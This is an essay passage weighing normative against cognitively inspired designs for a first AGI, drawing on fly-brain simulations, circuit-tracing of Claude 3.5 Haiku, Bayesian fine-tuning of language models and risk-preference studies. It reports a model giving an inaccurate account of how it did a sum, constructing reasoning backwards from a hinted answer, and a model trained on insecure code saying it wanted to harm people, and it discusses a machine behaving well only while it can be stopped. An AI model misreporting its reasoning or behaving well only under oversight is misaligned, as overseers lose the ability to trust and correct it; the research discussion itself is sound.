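The simulation's mistakes were also informative. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibitory neurons have no activity to suppress, and the simulation missed the effect of one such type. It also missed the effect of another type, which probably relies on slow chemical messengers. The simulation leaves these out, along with hunger and other internal states, direct electrical links between neurons, and differences in neurons' shape.

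In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this fly cannot form a memory, because nothing in the simulation changes the brain's connections. The simulation therefore can't show how an animal's goals change with experience, which is what Wang and Muehlhauser disagreed about.

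Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a simulation works as the animal does. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a fly's simulated body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked much like a fly. This taught them nothing about either animal, because the trained network could make up for the wrong brain. Someone who copied part of a human brain and trained the rest until the machine acted kindly could likewise wrongly conclude that it worked as a human brain does.

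Neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found a similar problem in the videos of virtual flies that spread online after a new map was released in September 2026. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he reports that one fly, which seemed to play a video game, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

Comparing activity inside the simulation with activity inside the animal is a stricter test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that links the fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles. When researchers prompted the model to walk left or right, a group of neurons that carry commands from the brain became active in a pattern like that of living flies. Activating those neurons while the model walked forward made it turn. Researchers can also use a simulation to find which neurons produce a behaviour. Pugliese, Chou and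 colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, removed neurons from a simulated nerve cord until they had isolated three that produce a walking rhythm.

These successes may not extend to human brains. Mineault notes that much of a fly's behavior comes from wiring that differs little between flies, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A map of a person's cortex would show the results of a lifetime of learning but not the rules that produced them.

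### Inside a language model

Language models learn on a huge scale. Researchers can record every number inside them but still have to work out what the numbers mean.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to follow the steps a network takes to reach an answer. The method replaces hard-to-read parts of the network with a substitute trained to give nearly the same results using units that are easier to interpret. It then graphs which units influenced which others. Anthropic used the method to study ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

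Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a test in which the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had already selected "rabbit" before it began the second line, and wrote towards that word. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit" inside the model, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Because these changes were made in the original model and had the predicted results, they are evidence that it planned the ending. A substitute could have reached the same output by different steps, as the worm's brain did in the fly's body.

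In another test, the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Newell's warning about unknown methods applies here, since the model's report would have misled a psychologist. When given a harder problem and a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the suggested number to find steps that led to it. Someone who read only the written steps would have mistaken them for a genuine calculation.

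As Goertzel hoped, the experiments produced findings that nobody had derived from theory. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. A person needed several hours to understand the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 1,000 such prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, and a single long task for an AI agent can involve more text than all 1,000 prompts combined.

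## Evidence that would decide the question

Unlike the systems that the fly simulations and circuit graphs describe, the first AGI does not exist yet, and there will be only one. If its builders choose a normative design, nobody will see how a cognitively inspired one would have behaved. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller systems, from separate parts of each design, and from trained systems that people have pushed towards one standard or the other.

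Such evidence can test narrow claims better than it can test a whole design. Anyone who says that one design would make the better first AGI is making at least four claims about it:

- It is feasible, so people can finish it before somebody builds an AGI in another way.
- It is predictable, so people can forecast what it will do in situations they have not tested.
- It stays safe as it becomes more capable.
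- It is affordable, so it does not need so much more computing power than its rivals that it arrives too late.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. An emulation of a kind and honest person might be predictable and safe but take a century to develop. A logical inductor is computable and has proven properties, but it is far too slow to use.

### Repairing a fault

To test feasibility, researchers could give the same faulty AI system to two teams, one working from a normative theory and the other using ordinary engineering. If good reasoning has a usable theory, the first team should find faults that the second misses, and its repairs should also work on new tasks. A sceptic would expect ordinary methods to find the same faults sooner. Daniel Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, and wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent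 design” work* that applied examples were the most likely thing to raise his estimate.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came close to running this test. They had language models act as booking assistants for simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the traveller preferred. The traveller's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time never changed, so a good assistant should have improved. For comparison, they wrote a program that started with equal probabilities for all 624 possible sets of preferences and updated them using Bayes' rule. After five rounds, the program chose the right flight 81% of the time, compared with 47% for human volunteers. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 37% after both the first and fifth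 rounds, barely better than guessing.

The comparison showed that the model learned little from the traveller's choices. Asking it to reason step by step, presenting the flights as numbers and extending the test to 30 rounds did not help much. Training it on the correct answers raised its score to 61%, while training it on the Bayesian program's guesses, many of which were wrong, raised it to 76%. A correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the traveller has not yet revealed, whereas the program's guess is the one the evidence so far supports. The improvement also carried over to tasks the model had not trained on, with its score rising from 37% to 66% for hotels and from 54% to 73% for shopping with real products.

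This repair came from a normative theory, but applying Bayes' rule to a complete list of travellers is much narrower than a theory of all good reasoning. Qiu and colleagues also did not test whether the method would help newer models that reason in words. Filbry and colleagues found that some of these models already come very close to the Bayesian answer in a controlled task.

A cognitively inspired design needs a similar test. One team could add a mechanism from psychology, such as ACT-R's rule for forgetting, to a system that keeps retrieving outdated facts. A second team could try to fix the same system without it. Supporters of the design should expect the human mechanism to work in situations that neither team prepared for.

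### What survives approximation

The repaired model only imitates the Bayesian program, so it may lack some of the program's good properties. Dewey had the same worry about HRAD and said he had not gathered evidence on it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined which of these properties the Gemma models from the flight experiment retained. The version trained on the program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. A Bayesian's conclusions should not depend on the order of the evidence, and shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version.

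The Bayesian-trained version's mistakes were also closer to the program's ranking of the flights. When this version disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. When the other version disagreed, it gave them 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the models' middle layers, and these were closer to the program's estimates in the Bayesian-trained version. Changing them partly changed the model's recommendations, though no single layer or position in the text accounted for the effect. When the researchers gave the model's estimates to the explicit program, it did no better with them than the model had. The model's remaining errors therefore came mainly from inaccurate estimates rather than from how it used them.

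So the model still followed the norm in its behaviour and partly in its mechanism, but an agreement rate of 84% does not guarantee compliance. The rate also provides little evidence about the training process. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that near-Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks do not show that training updates a network's weights by Bayes' rule.

Models trained to imitate an exact Bayesian program can also outperform it. They did so when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated travellers with 500 real people. The program treated people as always choosing according to their preferences, but real people sometimes do not.

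A stricter test would start from a proven property. For some infra-Bayesian learners, for example, four times as many rounds should produce only about twice the regret. Researchers could replace parts of the algorithm with versions that need less computation and repeat the measurement. If four times as many rounds now produced four times the regret, the learner would have stopped improving and the guarantee would no longer hold. Supporters of normative design should expect the property to weaken gradually, by an amount they can estimate in advance, while critics should expect it to hold in the test environments and fail without warning elsewhere.

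### Forecasts from norms and from psychology

To compare predictability, one team could forecast a system's behaviour from a normative model and another from human psychology, both before seeing any results. Suppose the system repeatedly chooses between a certain payment and a gamble. The normative team forecasts that it will always gamble, the psychology team forecasts that it will gamble 60% of the time, and it gambles 90% of the time. The squared errors are (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09. The approach with the lower average error over many new situations predicts the system better.

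*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) similarly compared the choices of 20 language models with those of 360 people and of an agent that always maximises its expected payoff, using the same gambles for all. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's, so the gambles separated the two standards well. The leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximiser. Conversational models resembled neither standard, with correlations below 0.5 with the maximiser and at most 0.42 with people. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain most of the difference between the two groups of models.

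For reasoning models, this favours the normative forecast. But the gambles were all variations on three basic pairs, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee a low squared error. If a model gambles 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in three situations and a forecaster predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is perfect but the squared error is 0.25 in each situation.

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory, psychologists' best-known account of how people choose between risky options, to each model's choices. On held-out choices between explicitly described gambles, the theory's squared error was 0.001 for GPT-5.1 and 0.050 for the conversational GPT-4.1. A good fit after the fact is little evidence that psychology explains a model's choices, because the theory has four adjustable numbers that let it describe both people and near-perfect maximisers.

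A fairer test is to forecast a model's choices using the values measured in people. In the standard estimate for prospect theory, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Leaving aside the theory's other parts, a person offered an even chance of winning £15 or losing £10 would value the gamble at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −£3.75 and refuse. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that prospect theory best described the choices of eight out of nine models, but that their weights on losses were only 0.88 to 1.59. At a weight of 1.1, the same gamble is worth +£2, so the model should accept. A forecast based on the human weight would have the right general form but get this choice wrong.

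Neither prospect theory nor expected utility theory describes the choices of every language model. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that prospect theory could not reliably summarise the choices of two fairly small models, and *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither theory captured the choices of Gemma 2 9B.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) had more success with a forecast based on decision theory in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models for 16 judgements or decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers to estimate how likely it considered an event, then used that single estimate to predict its other answers. For example, if missing a case of disease is twice as bad as a false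 alarm, an agent that maximises expected utility should order a test whenever the probability of disease is above one third.

For the most capable models, the estimated beliefs also predicted decisions in an area that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their formula. The squared error was roughly 60% to 80% lower than if they had always predicted the average response. Forecasts for weaker models were much less accurate. This is good evidence that a normative forecast can work in new situations, although the decisions all concerned unknowns with two possible answers, and Smolin and Wilder did not compare the forecast with one based on human psychology.

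Psychology might do better at forecasting how a model's character changes in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code might also say that it wanted to harm people. If someone secretly put security flaws in a customer's program, we would suspect them of worse intentions generally. Writing insecure code is not a sign of malice when the user asks for it, and training a model on the same code with that request included does not make it broadly hostile.

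The theory explains both results well, but other researchers had already published them. To make a forecast from it, psychologists could examine new training data and predict how often the model will misbehave in tests they have not seen. The tests would also need to use situations that are absent from the model's training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model may resemble people on a published experiment because its training data contained the experiment, in which case the resemblance may not extend to new experiments.

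Where people already reason as the norm requires, both teams will make the same forecast, so the test cannot decide between the two sides. In three sets of experiments, for example, *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) found that people's judgements were generally consistent with Bayesian inference in a small model of the situation that the researchers' program had put together. The forecasts would have to cover cases where people depart from the norm, such as the gambles Ge and colleagues chose.

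### Safety as capability grows

A design might be predictable at one level of ability and not at the next. To test this, each side could make its forecasts from a weak version of a system and leave them unchanged while researchers built stronger versions. Supporters of a normative design should expect failures only where an assumption of their theory is false. Supporters of a cognitively inspired design should expect honesty and sympathy to last even when the system could get away with lying.

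In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained a series of networks of increasing size to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that reduces a known quantity step by step. The task has an exactly correct answer, so they could separate consistent mistakes (bias) from random ones (variance). As the networks grew, variance came to account for most of the error. The larger networks were learning the correct objective faster than they were learning to minimise it reliably.

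Bias and variance need different remedies. Suppose a system has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, for a total error of 0.10. Averaging eight independent attempts reduces the variance to 0.01 and the total to 0.03. If the squared bias were 0.08 and the variance 0.02, averaging would reduce the total only to about 0.08, because the system would make nearly the same mistake each time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts made errors less random. But an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

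Forecasts from psychology may also stop working as training methods change. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure whether the assistant character accounts for all of a model's behaviour or whether something outside that character could have aims of its own, and they don't know how this will change in future models. A good forecasting record on today's models would therefore be weaker evidence about a model that had learned mostly from reward instead of from human text.

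No series of this kind can include the system that matters most, which is one that people can't switch off. A machine that behaves well only while people can stop it will pass every test they can safely run, so even a perfect record leaves some of this claim untested. Failures are more conclusive, because if a supposedly lasting motive disappears while people can still switch the system off, its supporters have little reason to trust that motive in a system no one can stop.

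### The price in computing power

The fairest way to compare the designs' computing needs would be to give each the same computing budget and tasks, then measure how much more computing the weaker system needs to catch up. If a normative design needs four times as much as a trained system, and the price of computing halves every two years, its builders will be about four years behind. A careful team might delay its rivals that long. If the design needs 1,000 times as much, its builders will be about 20 years behind.

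Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a broad set of tasks. The flight experiment gives some idea of what critics expect. Each traveller had one of five attitudes to each of four features, which makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the traveller who has no preferences. Eight features would give 390,624, which is 626 times as many. Qiu and colleagues did not build a Bayesian program for shopping with real products because they could not readily specify the possible preferences.

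Supporters of normative design can answer that a better approximation wouldn't have to list every traveller. They should expect the extra computing to remain a fairly constant multiple as tasks become harder, while critics should expect the multiple to grow. The test therefore needs tasks of several sizes, since a design that needs only twice as much computing on small problems could still be impractical on large ones. The same applies to a cognitively inspired design, whose supporters hope that evolution has found an efficient method.

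### How far a result should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a usable, precise theory of good reasoning exists. A team then uses a normative theory to repair a fault that other methods had missed. This person would have expected such a success with probability 0.6 if the theory exists and 0.2 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

P(theory | success) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

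The result was three times as likely if the theory exists as if it does not, and this likelihood ratio determines how far the belief should move. In the table, the 0.6 stays fixed and the other figure changes.

| Chance of success if no theory exists | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.81 |

The flight experiment probably belongs near the top of the table. Someone who doubts that reasoning has a complete theory could still expect Bayes' rule to help in a small problem with a known list of possibilities. Repairing a fault in an AI agent that works for days on open-ended tasks would deserve a much higher ratio, because the same person would not have expected it.

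A failure should change beliefs too. In the original example, the chance of failure was 0.4 if the theory exists and 0.8 if it does not, so a failure would lower the probability that it exists from 30% to about 18%. Anyone who would not lower it at all must think the test result is unrelated to whether the theory exists, and should then ignore a success as well.

Two successes, each with a ratio of three, would raise the probability to about 79%, but only if they were independent. The studies by Qiu and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same task and the same trained models, so the second adds much less evidence than a new experiment would. It would also help if both sides agreed on the ratio before seeing the result, because people can easily decide afterwards that they had expected it.

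Even a firm belief that the theory exists would not settle which design should come first. Suppose there is a 56% chance that it exists, a 50% chance that its guarantees would then hold in a real machine, and a 50% chance that such a machine would also be affordable. The chance of all three is only 14%.

### Disagreements that tests cannot settle

People could agree on every result and still disagree about what to do. Imagine that everyone accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe from building an AGI now and a 4% risk from building it ten years later with a better theory. During those ten years, a rival might finish first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the rival has a 40% chance of finishing first, the total risk from waiting is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 10.4%, slightly higher than the risk from building now. If an international agreement cuts that chance to 20%, the total falls to 7.2%. Whether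 to wait then depends on a judgement about how governments and companies will behave, and experiments on flight bookings or gambles can't settle that.

They might also disagree about whether 7.2% is acceptable. One person might accept it because an AGI could cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions during the delay. Another might think that no company has the right to impose even a 1% risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it. This disagreement is partly moral, and a normative theory of belief and choice does not resolve it.

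A long, unsuccessful search might not persuade anyone to stop waiting either. Suppose the chance that a usable theory exists is again 30%, and that researchers would have a 30% chance of finding it within ten years if it does. Failing to find it in that time would lower the probability that it exists only to 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23%. A theorist could reasonably ask for another decade, though an engineer who opposed waiting could point out that the odds had been poor from the beginning.
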